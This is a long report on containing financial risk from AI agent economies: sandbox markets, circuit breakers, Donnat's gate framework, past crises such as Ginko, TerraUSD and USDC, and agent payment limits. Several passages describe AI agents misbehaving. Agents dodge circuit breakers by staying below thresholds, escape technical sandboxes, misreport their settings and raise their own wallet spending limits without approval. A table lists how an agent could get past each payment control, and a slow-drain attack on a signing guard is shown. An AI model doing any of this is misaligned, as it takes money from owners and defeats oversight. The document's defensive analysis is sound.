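| Most that can leave on the first day | $4 billion | $200 million |
| Shortest time to turn the collateral into cash | Same day | Two days |

Limits on exposure would reduce the losses more. If outsiders could own no more than $500 million of agent assets, the same fall would cost them $300 million. If the lender lent only $400 million against the collateral, the collateral would still cover the full loan after the fall.

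Agentverse is the one platform for which there is a detailed account. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that it has a payment protocol but no lending, insurance or price discovery yet. The paper treats all three as feasible to build on a blockchain.

Insulation would also weaken as agent markets grew because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, it depends on how much of all economic activity passes through them. If outsiders again owned a fifth of a $1 trillion market, a 60% fall would cost them $120 billion. A cap of $200 million a day would let out 0.02% of the market's value, compared with 2% before, and firms that earned their revenue inside might not get enough out to pay wages. The operator would come under pressure to raise the cap, which would let more money leave in a crisis. Growth also makes people depend on agent markets in other ways. If hospitals ordered their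 supplies through agents, a collapse inside the sandbox could leave them short even if no money crossed the boundary.

### Circuit breakers inside the sandbox

The December follow-up adds controls that would act inside agent markets, before a fall had gone so far. Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned that a network of agents could together acquire artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task that people can routinely do, even if no single agent had it. But several of the controls would apply equally to a crash.

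Software would continuously monitor volatility and other indicators, such as a jump in transactions between agents, how fast agents create new tools, and whether one group is acquiring an unusual share of some resource. If an indicator passed its threshold, a mild response could raise transaction costs or limit how many requests the most active agents can make. The strongest response would pause all non-essential agent activity. A halt would automatically trigger an analysis, and the market could fully reopen only after the overseers had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Stock-market circuit breakers, by contrast, usually end after a set time.

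This condition makes a market less likely to reopen with the fault still in it. But if the cause is thousands of agents responding in the same way while each works correctly, there may be no fault to find, and the pause could last a long time. Someone would also have to decide in advance which activity is essential. A company whose treasury agent pays wages would presumably want an exemption, and each exemption would reduce the amount of activity a pause stops.

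In the earlier example of a thin market, the price would reach $23 in seven rounds if no buyers arrived. A transaction fee, one of the milder measures, would end the spiral if it made each agent sell fewer than 1.33 shares per dollar of decline instead of two, because the multiplier would then be below 1. But a fee of 50 cents a share is unlikely to deter an agent that expects the price to drop by another $5.

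The effect of a limit of two shares per agent per round does not depend on what the agents expect. If nobody bought, the price would still fall to $23, but at $1.50 a round it would take 50 rounds. That would give buyers about seven times as long to step in. If a round lasted one second, they would have 50 seconds, which is still too short for most people.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* provides some evidence from simulated markets with hundreds of language-model traders. One safeguard required agents to corroborate a headline before acting on it. When this check missed a random quarter of 800 agents, a fake headline still crashed the market in 80% to 100% of runs. When fast rule-based controls and hard limits outside the language model were added, no run crashed, even if the check missed half of the agents. The added controls use prices and positions, which a broker can see, so they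 work even if all the agents think alike.

The simulations also suggest that a hard limit should stop an agent from trading but not force it to sell its holdings. Forced sales by hundreds of agents with similar positions would set off the same spiral as in the thin market. However, the simulated brokers could enforce limits on every agent, and a sandbox spread over many platforms might have nobody able to do this.

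Capable agents might also learn to avoid triggering a breaker. Tomašev and colleagues think such agents would probably stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions. They therefore recommend changing the thresholds over time and keeping them hidden, much as auditors do not tell a company exactly what they will check. However, a firm could not then predict when its agents might lose access to their money.

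Automated overseers would have to do most of the monitoring, because agents act too quickly for people to follow. Tomašev and colleagues would let automated systems place temporary holds on accounts and pass only the most difficult or serious cases to human experts. The December paper relies on several layers of defence failing largely independently of one another. That may be too optimistic if the overseers are themselves language models, given the correlated errors that Ross and colleagues found. The same false headline could mislead both an overseer and the agents it supervises. Tomašev and colleagues warn that somebody who gained control of the central infrastructure could switch off the safeguards or use them as a weapon, and they acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed.

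Each agent in the economic sandbox would also run in a technical sandbox, which restricts the files, networks and computers it can reach. The economic sandbox restricts what the agent's money can buy and where its losses can go. An agent can lose large sums through trades its owner allowed without ever leaving its technical sandbox. If it did get out, it might gain access to ordinary bank accounts, and a separate currency would then be little protection. Technical isolation failed in laboratory tests in 2026, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) suggested that agent escapes might be "the new normal".

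### Gates that depend on the agent

"Permeability" covers many kinds of contact between agents and the human economy. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency*, a conceptual workshop paper from 2026, divides the boundary into six gates. Regulators or companies could open, close or set conditions on each one separately. Most of the restrictions in the table are Donnat's own illustrations.

| Gate | What it controls | Example of a restriction |
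|---|---|---|
| Legal interfaces | Whether agents can own property, make contracts and bear liability | The firm keeps all liability |
| Financial infrastructure | Access to payments, accounts, trading platforms and credit | Payments allowed, borrowing only with human approval |
| Digital infrastructure | Access to platforms, networks and data | A limit on the rate of data requests |
| Physical infrastructure | Use of robots, vehicles and logistics | No control of vehicles |
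| Resource access | Access to energy and computing power | A ceiling on computing power |
| Labour market | Whether agents can offer services and accept work | Human approval of each task |

Donnat considers the legal gate logically prior to the others, because their rules can apply only to a legally recognised party. But keeping it closed would not stop payments, since an agent can pay from a stablecoin wallet without legal standing.

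How far a gate should open would depend on the agent. Donnat rates an agent's autonomy on eight dimensions:

- perception, or choosing which data to take in
- modelling, or interpreting the data
- planning
- decision-making
- execution, or carrying out actions
- orchestration, or creating and directing other agents
- memory
- learning

A single score would hide important differences between agents. An agent that searches the whole internet for trading ideas but cannot place an order might get the same score as one that reads a fixed set of data and trades without restriction.

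Donnat's central claim is that systemic risk comes from the combination of agent and gates. If *a* stands for the agent's eight settings and *m* for the state of the six gates, the claim rests on this relationship:

actual actions ⊆ practicable actions(a, m) ∩ authorised actions(a, m) ⊆ theoretically possible actions(a)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∩ means "both at once". An agent's actions therefore lie within what it is both able and allowed to do, and both of these depend on the gates as well as on the agent. The formula does not always hold, because agents can break rules, as Donnat acknowledges. When one does, its actions are no longer contained in the authorised set and only the practicable limits remain, so a gate that physically blocks a payment is more effective than one that only prohibits it.

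Donnat illustrates the claim with a start-up whose agent trades shares. The agent analyses news and plans its own strategies, but both the company and the trading platform limit the size of its positions. Under competitive pressure, the company removes its own limits and lets the agent use derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. People at the company still have to sign those contracts, so Donnat considers the risk contained. Later, a new law lets automated entities make binding financial commitments, and clearing houses begin to accept positions directly from agents. Neither the company nor the lawmakers intended it, but the agent can now take on obligations faster than anyone can supervise, and its counterparties may not know that they are dealing with an agent.

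The example makes a good case for reviewing a company's limits whenever the law or market access changes. The claim that the first change was harmless is less convincing. If a thousand companies removed their position limits at the same time, their agents could cause a crash in ordinary shares even with the legal barrier still in place.

In a more extreme scenario, an agent creates many other agents, uses their revenue to obtain a loan, and buys a majority of the company that deployed it. Donnat would prevent this by requiring a verified human's approval before any agent that can create or coordinate others borrows money or buys shares. Such agents could still make ordinary payments without it. That rule would not have protected the lender in the example above, because the borrower was an outside investor, not an agent. Protecting the lender would have required a rule about what collateral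 it could accept.

The framework also covers only one agent at a boundary at a time, although Donnat expects the most serious risks to be collective. A gate that checked agents one by one could still let through the million treasury transfers. Even a single agent would be hard to check, because the gate would need reliable information about the agent's settings, and the agent might misreport them. Donnat thinks this problem must be solved before such gates can be used in practice.

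## Has separating one economy from another contained crises before?

Donnat's gates have never been tested in a crisis, because nobody has built a large sandbox economy for agents. The nearest precedents are a virtual world where a bank failed in 2007, a stablecoin that collapsed in 2022, and another stablecoin that fell below a dollar for a weekend in 2023.

### A bank run in Second Life

Second Life is an online world where people use animated characters to socialise, build houses and trade. Its currency, the Linden dollar, is in principle only for buying virtual goods, but users could buy it with a credit card and sell it for US dollars, at about 270 to one in 2007. Linden Lab, the company behind Second Life, ran an exchange for these trades, but its terms of service said the company would not redeem the currency (MIT Technology Review, 2007). Users who wanted to cash out therefore needed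 a buyer, and Linden Lab did not have to sell reserves to pay them.

Ginko Financial took deposits in Second Life through virtual cash machines and offered interest of up to 69.7% a year, according to the ECB's *Virtual currency schemes* (2012). In the summer of 2007, Linden Lab banned gambling there. MIT Technology Review's *Financial Woes in Second Life* (2007) estimates that the ban wiped out about 5% of the virtual economy. A run on Ginko followed.

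Ginko limited withdrawals to 5,000 Linden dollars a day, or about $19. Such a limit helps only if the bank has assets it can sell in the meantime. *Ginko Wrapup* (Duranske, 2007), a lawyer's running account of the collapse, reports that the operator admitted he had no liquid assets. He had put some of the money into Second Life shares that he could not sell for what he had paid, some into websites, and some into monthly payments to himself and his staff. One afternoon, about 3 million Linden dollars left Ginko in what looked like a single transaction, while customers at the main cash machine could withdraw almost nothing. The operator reportedly said it was a trade. Ginko later turned the deposits into bonds, which plunged in value and ceased to exist in October.

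The ECB puts the loss at around $750,000, but it relies on a Second Life newspaper. *The Fleecing of the Avatars* (MIT Technology Review, 2007) gives Duranske's estimate of up to $700,000. That is consistent with the 190 million Linden dollars of deposits shown on Ginko's website, though nobody audited either figure. The depositors bore the loss. One, a parks employee near Chicago, lost $144, and others reported losing thousands.

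Residents held a little over $13 million worth of Linden dollars at the time, so Ginko's deposits equaled about 5% of the money supply. The same share of the US money supply would be roughly $1 trillion, more than any American bank has ever held when it failed. Yet there is no sign that the collapse harmed any ordinary bank. The ECB considered the supply of Linden dollars too small to influence any state's economy and thought that even a sudden fall in their value would hurt only Second Life's users.

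From 22 January 2008, Linden Lab prohibited anyone in Second Life from offering interest without a bank charter or government registration. Its *Policy regarding inworld banks* explained that several banks had already defaulted and others probably would. The company added that it "can't and won't become a virtual banking regulator". *Second Life Welcomes Bank Regulators*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called outside regulation inevitable because thieves could exchange stolen Linden dollars for real ones.

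Linden Lab could enforce its ban because all of Second Life ran on its own systems. No company has that power over agents spread across 26 blockchains. But Finextra's *Second Life cracks down on unregulated banks* reports that residents rushed to withdraw from the remaining banks as news of the ban spread, and ABA Journal's *Second Life Lesson* describes players who couldn't get their money out. An operator that announces a restriction in advance may start the run it wants to prevent.

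### TerraUSD and the limits of a "self-contained" economy

TerraUSD was supposed to stay at one dollar without ordinary reserves. Holders could always swap one TerraUSD for $1 worth of Luna, another token from the same company, Terraform Labs, and vice versa. If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for $1 of Luna, sell the Luna and keep two cents. Enough of these purchases would push TerraUSD back up to a dollar.

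This works only while people want Luna. With Luna at $50, swapping $1 billion of TerraUSD creates 20 million new Luna. At $1, it creates a billion, and at one cent it creates 100 billion. The new Luna lowers the price, so the next swap creates even more. Unlike the agents in the thin market, Terra's sellers could not run out of Luna to sell, because the swaps kept creating more.

FSOC's *Report on Digital Asset Financial Stability Risks and Regulation* (2022), from the council of US financial regulators, describes the collapse of TerraUSD, which had a market value of over $18 billion when it fell well below a dollar on 9 May 2022. Several platforms halted trading in it, but within days it was almost worthless. As with Ginko, high interest had attracted much of the money. Anchor, a lending service that promised high returns on TerraUSD, held more than $17 billion of assets at the start of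 May.

Terraform's founder, Do Kwon, promoted Terra as a self-contained financial world with its own money, payment system, stock market and savings bank. *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, suggests that this separation was largely fictional. When TerraUSD slipped below 92 cents in May 2021, the swap mechanism failed to restore its price, and Kwon secretly arranged for an outside trading firm to buy millions of dollars' worth of the coin. A year later the market was about nine times larger, and he could not repeat the rescue. Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025 and received a 15-year sentence.

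Institutions and ordinary people who invested in TerraUSD and Luna lost over $40 billion. *Crypto shocks and retail losses* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023) reports that the total value of all crypto assets fell by over $450 billion in May and June 2022. That figure is based on market prices, not the money people had paid in, and other bad news also affected prices in those months.

The losses spread within crypto as in the earlier example of a lender with agent assets as collateral. Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund, had reportedly lost heavily on Luna. Loans to the fund made up about 60% of the loan book of Voyager, a crypto platform. When the fund failed, Voyager limited withdrawals and then filed for bankruptcy. Prosecutors also blamed Kwon's lies for a series of crises that included the collapse of the FTX exchange six months later, according to Bloomberg's *Do Kwon Should Get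 12 Years for ‘Colossal’ Crypto Fraud, US Says* (2025). But they were arguing for a tough sentence, and a court had separately convicted FTX's founder of fraud, so Terra is at most part of the explanation for FTX's collapse.

Small investors probably did worse than large ones. Cornelli and colleagues found that in the days after the Terra shock, holdings fell in wallets with more than 1,000 bitcoin and rose in wallets with less than one. They also simulated app users who each bought $100 of bitcoin a month. By December 2022, the median user would have lost $431 of the $900 invested.

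### Did the losses reach the banks?

FSOC concluded that traditional markets had kept functioning because crypto was still small and had few connections to them. Cornelli and colleagues tested this by comparing countries. If crypto losses damaged the wider economy, share prices should have fallen and financial conditions worsened most in the countries where crypto app use was most common. They found at best a weak relationship between app use and either measure over the seven days after the Terra and FTX shocks.

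The test compares countries, so it could not detect a shock that hit them all equally, and one week of share prices is weak evidence about banks. Sixteen days after Cornelli and colleagues published their results on 20 February 2023, Silvergate, a Californian bank that specialised in crypto firms, announced that it would wind itself down. Its crypto customers had withdrawn about $8 billion in the last quarter of 2022, after FTX failed, and it had sold securities at a loss to pay them. Silvergate's depositors got their money back, but its closure showed that crypto losses could destroy a bank that depended on crypto firms for funding, even if it had never bought their tokens.

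A boundary gate that only limited banks' purchases of agent assets would not have prevented this. The gate would also need to limit how much a bank could rely on deposits from firms inside the sandbox.

### When a bank run reached a stablecoin

In the third case, the shock travelled in the opposite direction. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, and that day Circle, which issues USDC, disclosed that the bank still held $3.3 billion of USDC's roughly $40 billion of reserves. Deposit insurance covered only $250,000 of that. By Saturday, USDC was trading below 88 cents.

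The missing deposits alone cannot explain that price. Even if Circle had lost all $3.3 billion, the remaining reserves would have covered about 92 cents per coin. But the banks were closed for the weekend, so holders could not redeem their coins for dollars. The market for the coins stayed open, and holders who wanted dollars before Monday had to sell to buyers willing to wait and risk further bad news. The price recovered after the US authorities announced on Sunday that they would protect all the bank's depositors.

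People who sold at the bottom lost about 12 cents on the dollar, while those who held on lost nothing. The shock also spread to DAI, a stablecoin partly backed by USDC, which fell well below a dollar too. Banning agents from the banking system would not have stopped this, because the danger came from USDC's reserves, which were already outside the crypto economy. A similar weekend now would reduce the value of the USDC in agents' wallets even if every agent worked perfectly.

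### Why two of the shocks stayed inside

| | Ginko, 2007 | TerraUSD, 2022 | USDC, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About $0.7 million of deposits | Over $18 billion, plus Luna | About $40 billion |
| Backing | Virtual shares and websites | Luna and some bitcoin | Bank deposits and short-term US government debt |
| Borrowing | None reported | Heavy, mainly from crypto lenders | Crypto traders used it as collateral |
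| Path of the shock | Stayed in Second Life | Spread through crypto | From a bank into crypto |
| Who lost | Depositors | Investors and crypto lenders | Holders who sold early |

Size clearly mattered for Ginko, but size alone does not explain why TerraUSD's collapse left the wider economy mostly unharmed. Losses of several hundred billion dollars on American mortgages helped start the 2008 financial crisis, and Cornelli and colleagues' figure for crypto losses is of the same order. The difference was that in 2008, banks and other lenders at the centre of the financial system held much of the mortgage debt and had borrowed heavily to buy it.

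Crypto was also highly leveraged. Some overseas platforms advertised contracts that let customers take positions 125 times as large as the money they put in, so a 0.8% price move against them would wipe out that money. But most of the lenders against crypto assets were crypto firms, so their failures stayed largely within crypto. A sandbox would lose that protection if ordinary banks accepted agent assets as collateral.

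A stablecoin's reserves expose it to losses in other markets, and selling them can spread its own losses to those markets. A foundation connected to Terra had reportedly collected $3.5 billion of bitcoin to defend TerraUSD. If it sold that bitcoin during the crisis, as observers suspect, the sale may have helped lower the price for people who had never owned a Terra token. The run on Tether, the largest stablecoin, is more reassuring. FSOC notes that Tether fell as low as 94 cents on 11 May 2022 and recovered to almost a dollar within a day. Its market value dropped from about $83 billion to $74 billion by 18 May, without visibly disrupting the markets for the traditional assets it claimed to hold.

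The final difference is whether outsiders used the asset as money. Kwon claimed that the Korean payment app Chai processed billions of dollars of transactions on the Terra blockchain. Chai actually used ordinary payment networks, and Terraform copied the transactions onto the blockchain to make it look busy. The claim deceived investors, but shoppers could still pay after Terra collapsed because Chai didn't depend on it. If the claim had been true, the failure of a token that most Koreans had never heard of could have interrupted their purchases. An agent economy that pays for groceries and wages would be closer to the system Kwon described, so its failure could interrupt those payments.

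### Stablecoins' links to banks and government debt

FSOC's *Fact Sheet Report on Digital Asset Financial Stability Risks and Regulation* (2022) warned that crypto could threaten the US financial system if its scale or its links to that system grew without proper regulation. Both have grown since, and so has regulation. The issuer of Tether reported in 2025 that it held more than $100 billion of US government debt. The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to back their coins fully with assets such as cash, bank deposits and short-term government debt. EU rules direct more of the reserves to banks, requiring issuers to hold at least 30% as deposits, or 60% for the most significant coins.

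These rules make another TerraUSD unlikely among regulated coins, but they strengthen the connection that hurt USDC. Suppose 100,000 people each move $10,000 from a bank account into a stablecoin, and the issuer deposits the $1 billion at one bank. Insurance covered all of the original deposits but covers almost none of the issuer's. The issuer has a strong reason to withdraw the money at the first sign of trouble, and the bank could lose $1 billion in deposits through that single decision.

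Government debt is safer, but an issuer facing a run may have to sell a lot of it quickly. The BIS working paper *Stablecoins and Safe Asset Prices* (Ahmed and Aldasoro, 2025) estimated that an inflow of about $3.5 billion into dollar stablecoins lowered the yield on three-month US government debt by 0.02 to 0.025 percentage points within ten days, and that outflows raised it by two to three times as much. If the effect grew in proportion, an outflow of $9 billion, about as much as Tether lost in May 2022, would raise the yield by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, which would be noticeable but not a crisis. A much larger run might have a disproportionate effect, especially if other investors were selling at the same time.

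### How far the comparison holds for agents

None of these economies consisted of fast, adaptive agents. Ginko's collapse took weeks and TerraUSD's took days. The authorities had a weekend to decide what to do about USDC, partly because people couldn't redeem it while banks were closed. If agents could redeem at any hour, an issuer might have to sell reserves before anyone had time to decide on a response.

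Human stubbornness also slowed the crises. Some people still put small sums into Ginko while others queued to withdraw their money, and one commenter on Duranske's account argued for leaving money there on principle. In 2022, small investors bought the bitcoin that large holders were selling. They probably regretted it, but they gave the market some buyers. AI agents that all respond to a crisis in the same way might not provide any.

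Crypto did have one automatic feature that creates a risk like the one from agents. Many platforms sell a borrower's collateral as soon as its value falls below a threshold, and FSOC points to very high volumes of such sales when bitcoin fell in 2021 and 2022. It also warns that when a busy blockchain becomes expensive to use, borrowers may be unable to add collateral in time to avoid a forced sale. The proposal to raise transaction costs in a sandbox during a crisis has the same problem, because the higher fees could block payments that would have prevented some of the selling. Exempting collateral payments would help if the operator could identify them.

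The two cases where losses stayed mostly inside are also weak evidence that a deliberately built boundary works. Neither Linden Lab nor Terraform had designed one to protect the outside economy, and users could convert both currencies into dollars. The wider economy avoided serious losses mainly because it did not depend on either currency. That protection may not last if a currency grows quickly, as TerraUSD did when its market value rose about ninefold in the year before it collapsed.

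## How do payment systems limit what an agent can spend, and do the limits hold?

A boundary around agent markets would do little for a café owner whose agent pays with an ordinary card, so her protection has to come from the payment system. Suppose she asks the agent to keep the café supplied with coffee and gives it a 30-day mandate to spend up to $100 per payment and $500 per day. These limits protect her only if somebody checks them before the money moves and the agent can't change them.

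### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

The mandate starts as a form on the owner's phone that identifies the agent and sets the limits, the end date and perhaps a list of suppliers. She approves it with her fingerprint, and the phone adds a digital signature, a code that only her secret key can produce but anyone can check. If somebody later changes $100 to $1,000, the signature no longer matches the text. A valid signature shows that her phone signed the mandate, though she may not have read it.

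The agent then finds a roaster selling beans for $84. The roaster may want to know whom it is dealing with, so the agent signs its messages with its own key. The roaster looks up which company registered the key, so it knows where to send a complaint. The key is much less useful for predicting what the agent will do, because the company can replace the underlying model and keep the same key.

At checkout, the roaster fixes the basket and the price, so the purchase can be compared with the mandate. The roaster can check that $84 is less than $100, that the 30 days have not run out, and that it is on the list of suppliers. It can't check the daily limit, because it doesn't know what the agent has spent elsewhere. If the agent has already paid other shops $450 that day, the beans would take the total to $534.

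Only a party that sees every payment, such as the bank that issued the card or the company that runs the wallet, can enforce a limit on an agent's total spending. It has to keep a running total and update it before approving the next payment. Otherwise, two $50 payments arriving at the same moment could both pass when only $50 of the allowance is left. Agents could easily pay two shops in the same second, which people rarely do.

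A signed mandate looks just as valid after the owner has cancelled it, so whoever approves the payment also has to check an up-to-date record, as a card issuer does to block stolen cards. If the agent has already signed an authorisation for one stablecoin payment, the recipient may be able to use it until it expires, even if the owner has since cancelled the agent's mandate.

The limits can't undo a payment once it settles. A card customer can still dispute the charge, but someone who sent a stablecoin usually has to ask the recipient to return it.

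None of these checks tests whether the café needs more coffee, so a fortieth bag of beans from an approved roaster, at $84, passes all of them. The purchase may also involve more than one agent, for example if the café's agent pays another to compare prices. Gong therefore argues that checking whether the account was authorised is not enough, because every step with economic consequences has to stay within the mandate.

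### Who enforces the limit?

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard way to record what a user has approved. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a linked Payment Mandate for how it pays. Without the link, somebody could use an approval for $84 of coffee to pay for $84 of something else.

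Both mandates come in an open and a closed form, according to *AP2 Protocol Explained*, a guide from the stablecoin company Eco. The open form suits an owner who sets conditions in advance and is not there when the agent shops. The closed form covers one specific order.

AP2 produces a record that a payment is approved, but does not move the money itself. Eco notes that any card network, bank or stablecoin ledger can act on that record. The specification sets out what each party must verify, and the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute. The limit therefore holds only if the merchant and the payment companies do their checks. If a merchant already had the café's card number and ignored the mandate, AP2 alone would not stop the charge.

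More than 60 companies, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, backed AP2 at its launch, which shows that companies want a common standard. In April 2026, Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords. But Lumar (2026), a website-analysis company, knew of no verified production use by a third party as of 28 July. It is still unknown whether the mandates hold up against real fraud and mistakes.

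Mastercard and Visa adapted card tokens, which phone wallets already use, for AI agents. A token works only under certain conditions and replaces the card number, so the agent never needs to see the number. In the versions the two networks presented in 2025, a token can belong to one agent, and the cardholder can set limits on it. The bank that issued the card can refuse a payment that exceeds those limits, and cancelling the token stops the agent without cancelling the card.

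Mastercard has worked with Google on Verifiable Intent. The unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu describes it as a tamper-proof log of the agent actions that a user authorised. Such a log would help to settle a dispute over whether the user authorised a purchase, but it would not block the payment.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. In the original version, the shopper confirms a purchase and the payment provider issues a token that only one seller can charge, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time. The agent passes the token to the seller, which charges it through a payment processor. The processor has its own record of the terms, so it rejects charges from a different seller or for a higher amount.

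A limit on each token suits a shopper who approves each purchase. The café owner doesn't want to approve each one, so somebody has to decide how many tokens her agent may request. A hundred tokens for $84 each would total $8,400, even though each was within its own limit.

The x402 protocol for stablecoin payments leaves spending limits to the wallet. Each signed authorisation typically fixes the amount, the recipient and a period of validity, and works only once, but it doesn't show how much the agent has already spent that day. In some wallets, a provider holds the signing key and applies the owner's policy before it signs. Other wallets are smart contracts, which are programs on the ledger that reject transfers if they break the contract's rules.

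| Design | Where the limit is | Who enforces it | When an agent might get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Signed mandates | The merchant and payment companies that verify them | It can use the owner's signing key, or nobody checks |
| Card networks' agent tokens | Systems of the network and the card issuer | The network and the issuer | It can change settings in the owner's banking app |
| OpenAI and Stripe | A token for one seller and amount | The payment processor | It can obtain new tokens without the owner |
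| x402 with a wallet policy | The wallet provider's system or a smart contract | The provider or the contract | It holds the key or can edit the policy |

Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine out of ten AI models they tested could raise their own spending limits on one company's stablecoin wallets without human approval, according to BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* (2026).

The spending control and everything that can change it therefore have to be outside the agent's reach. If the card issuer enforces a $500 limit but the agent can open the banking app and raise it to $5,000, the issuer will enforce $5,000. Confirmation codes don't help if they go to an inbox the agent manages. A sensible arrangement would let anyone, including the agent, lower the limit, but require the owner to confirm an increase on a device the agent can't operate.

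### How much could one agent lose?

The café owner's mandate gives her a simple worst case:

maximum loss = daily limit × number of days = $500 × 30 = $15,000

The $100 cap per payment does not appear in the formula. It forces the agent to make at least 150 payments to lose the full amount, which gives the owner more chances to notice. By itself, the cap would hardly limit the loss, because an agent making ten $100 payments a minute would spend $60,000 in an hour.

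The worst case also depends on how the system counts a day. If the allowance resets at midnight and the mandate begins at noon, the 30 days include parts of 31 calendar days, and the worst case becomes $15,500. The agent could also spend $500 just before midnight and $500 just after, so the owner might lose $1,000 within minutes. A $500 limit on any 24-hour period would prevent that.

An approved-recipient list limits whom the agent can pay. The agent could still spend $15,000, but only with, say, three suppliers the owner already knows. She might end up with far too much coffee, though the suppliers would probably take some of it back. If she also gave each supplier a monthly cap, with the three caps totaling $600, the agent could spend at most $600 a month.

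| Arrangement | Most the agent can spend | Most that can go to an unapproved recipient |
|---|---|---|
| $100 a payment, $500 a day, 30 days | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| The same, with an approved-recipient list | $15,000 | $0 |
| The same list, with supplier caps totalling $600 | $600 | $0 |
| No list, but a 7-day mandate | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| No list, but the owner cancels after two days | $1,000 | $1,000 |
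| No list, but a prepaid wallet with only $300 in it | $300 | $300 |

A single broad entry can defeat a list of approved payees. Adding an online marketplace with thousands of sellers, for example, would let the agent pay nearly anyone. The agent must also be unable to add payees, for the same reason it must be unable to raise its spending limit.

A shorter mandate reduces the loss in proportion, provided that the owner reviews the payments before renewing. If the café's mandate renewed automatically every week, the $3,500 limit would apply to each week and there would be no limit on the total. The World Bank has called for short-lived, task-specific agent permissions, with human confirmation for high-risk actions, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents may shift where consumers abandon bank onboarding*.

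The prepaid wallet is the crudest arrangement in the table and probably the hardest to defeat, because it limits spending even if every other check fails. It only works if the agent can't borrow or top up the wallet from the owner's main account. It wouldn't work for a treasury agent, whose job is to manage all of a company's cash.

The formula also holds only if one party counts all the spending. The Bundesbank expects that complex payment processes will usually involve several specialised agents at once. If the café used five, each with its own $500 limit and no shared total, the worst case would be $75,000.

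Another gap is that the mandate limits payments but not the debts an agent can create. The agent might sign the café up for a $90 monthly subscription with a minimum term of two years. The first payment would pass every check, but the owner could still owe more than $2,000 after the mandate expires. A payment system has no access to that contract, so the supplier would have to check whether the agent had authority to sign it.

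The worst case also covers only one customer. A million agents with the same mandate could together move $500 million in a day without any of them violating it.

### Tests of checks made before signing

A coffee order is fairly easy to check because the request shows the amount and the recipient. An agent with a crypto wallet can also exchange tokens or call other people's programs, and the effects of those actions are harder to see from the request. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tests a guard that stands between such an agent and the signing key. The guard runs each transaction the agent proposes on a copy of the ledger to see what would leave and enter the wallet, and signs only if the result complies with the owner's policy.

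The policy allows approved payments and sets a limit on how much any other transaction can lose:

L ≤ 0.03 × V + $25

V is the value that leaves the wallet, excluding approved payments, and L is the part of V that isn't replaced by something of equal value. The agent may lose up to $325 on a $10,000 exchange of tokens, an allowance meant to cover fees and price movements. The guard also makes sure that the rule would hold if prices were up to 0.5% higher or lower than those in its data.

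The real transaction can still differ from the trial run, because the ledger may change in between. The guard therefore attaches conditions to its signature. If the trial run brought in tokens worth $9,950, the wallet will cancel the whole exchange unless it receives at least 99% of that amount, about $9,850. Other conditions protect approved payees, for example by cancelling a payment if less than the expected amount arrives.

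Ghosh compared the guard with simpler defences in 260 scripted scenarios, of which 140 were harmful and 120 were legitimate:

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Legitimate scenarios allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of permitted contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Trial run and policy check only | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| Full guard with attached conditions | 93.6% | 97.5% |

The last two rows differ because of 50 scenarios in which conditions changed after the check. The trial run alone missed all 50, but with the full guard the attacker gained nothing in any of them.

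These are encouraging results from a small test. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the guard, and warns that 93.6% is not an estimate of real-world performance. The 140 harmful scenarios consist of 14 types of attack, each in ten variants with different random amounts. The guard stopped every variant of 13 types, but only one of the ten variants of the 14th. The published margin of error, 88% to 97%, was calculated as if all 140 scenarios were independent. Counting each type once would widen it to roughly 69% to 99%, and even that range is valid only if the 14 types are representative of what attackers would try.

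Rerunning the tests on the same code and scenarios gave identical results, but an audit of the first draft was more informative. It found a flaw that would have let part of a payment go astray without the guard counting it as a loss. To the paper's credit, Ghosh fixed the flaw and reported how much difference it made. But the flaw suggests that others might remain in a guard that few people have examined.

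The type of attack that got through drained funds slowly over 20 to 30 exchanges. Each lost about 1.8%, within the 3% allowance, so checks on single transactions could not catch it. A $5,000 budget for the whole session limited the loss to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. The budget serves the same purpose as the café's daily limit and has the same weakness if it resets too easily, since ten sessions could lose up to $50,000.

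A tight budget also blocks legitimate transactions. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 such transactions, with ordinary fees and price movements counting towards the $5,000 budget. In three of the sessions the budget ran out after 23 to 31 transactions, and the guard refused nine transactions as a result. An owner whose agent keeps stopping in the middle of the day will be tempted to raise the limit.

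Another option is to have a second AI system review what the first one proposes. On a subset of 120 scenarios, a reviewer based on one of Anthropic's Claude models prevented 58.3% of the harmful ones, while the guard prevented 93.3%. The reviewer did detect some risky transactions before any harm occurred, which the guard can't do. When shown the trial run, the reviewer refused more of one type of attack but approved all five examples of another, up from two, because the trial run showed no problems. A reviewer is therefore better used with a hard limit than in place of one.

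The guard works only if it holds the signing key. If the agent can sign by itself, Ghosh's proof does not apply, however good the policy is. The proof also does not cover authorisations that the agent signs outside a transaction and someone else submits later. Payments over x402 usually work that way, so the guard would need a separate check for them.

See and Tan (2026), in *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails*, put the check on the ledger. The buyer's agent signs a payment authorisation much like an x402 authorisation. A second agent submits it to a smart contract, which checks whether the payment meets sanctions rules and whether the buyer has shown where the money came from. The contract returns pass, fail or pending, and the money moves immediately only if the payment passes.

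In one of the paper's two demonstrations, every check passed and the payment settled. In the other, the payment was large enough that the buyer had to document the source of the money. The second agent proposed splitting the payment. One part settled at once, and a contract held the rest in escrow until the buyer supplied the evidence.

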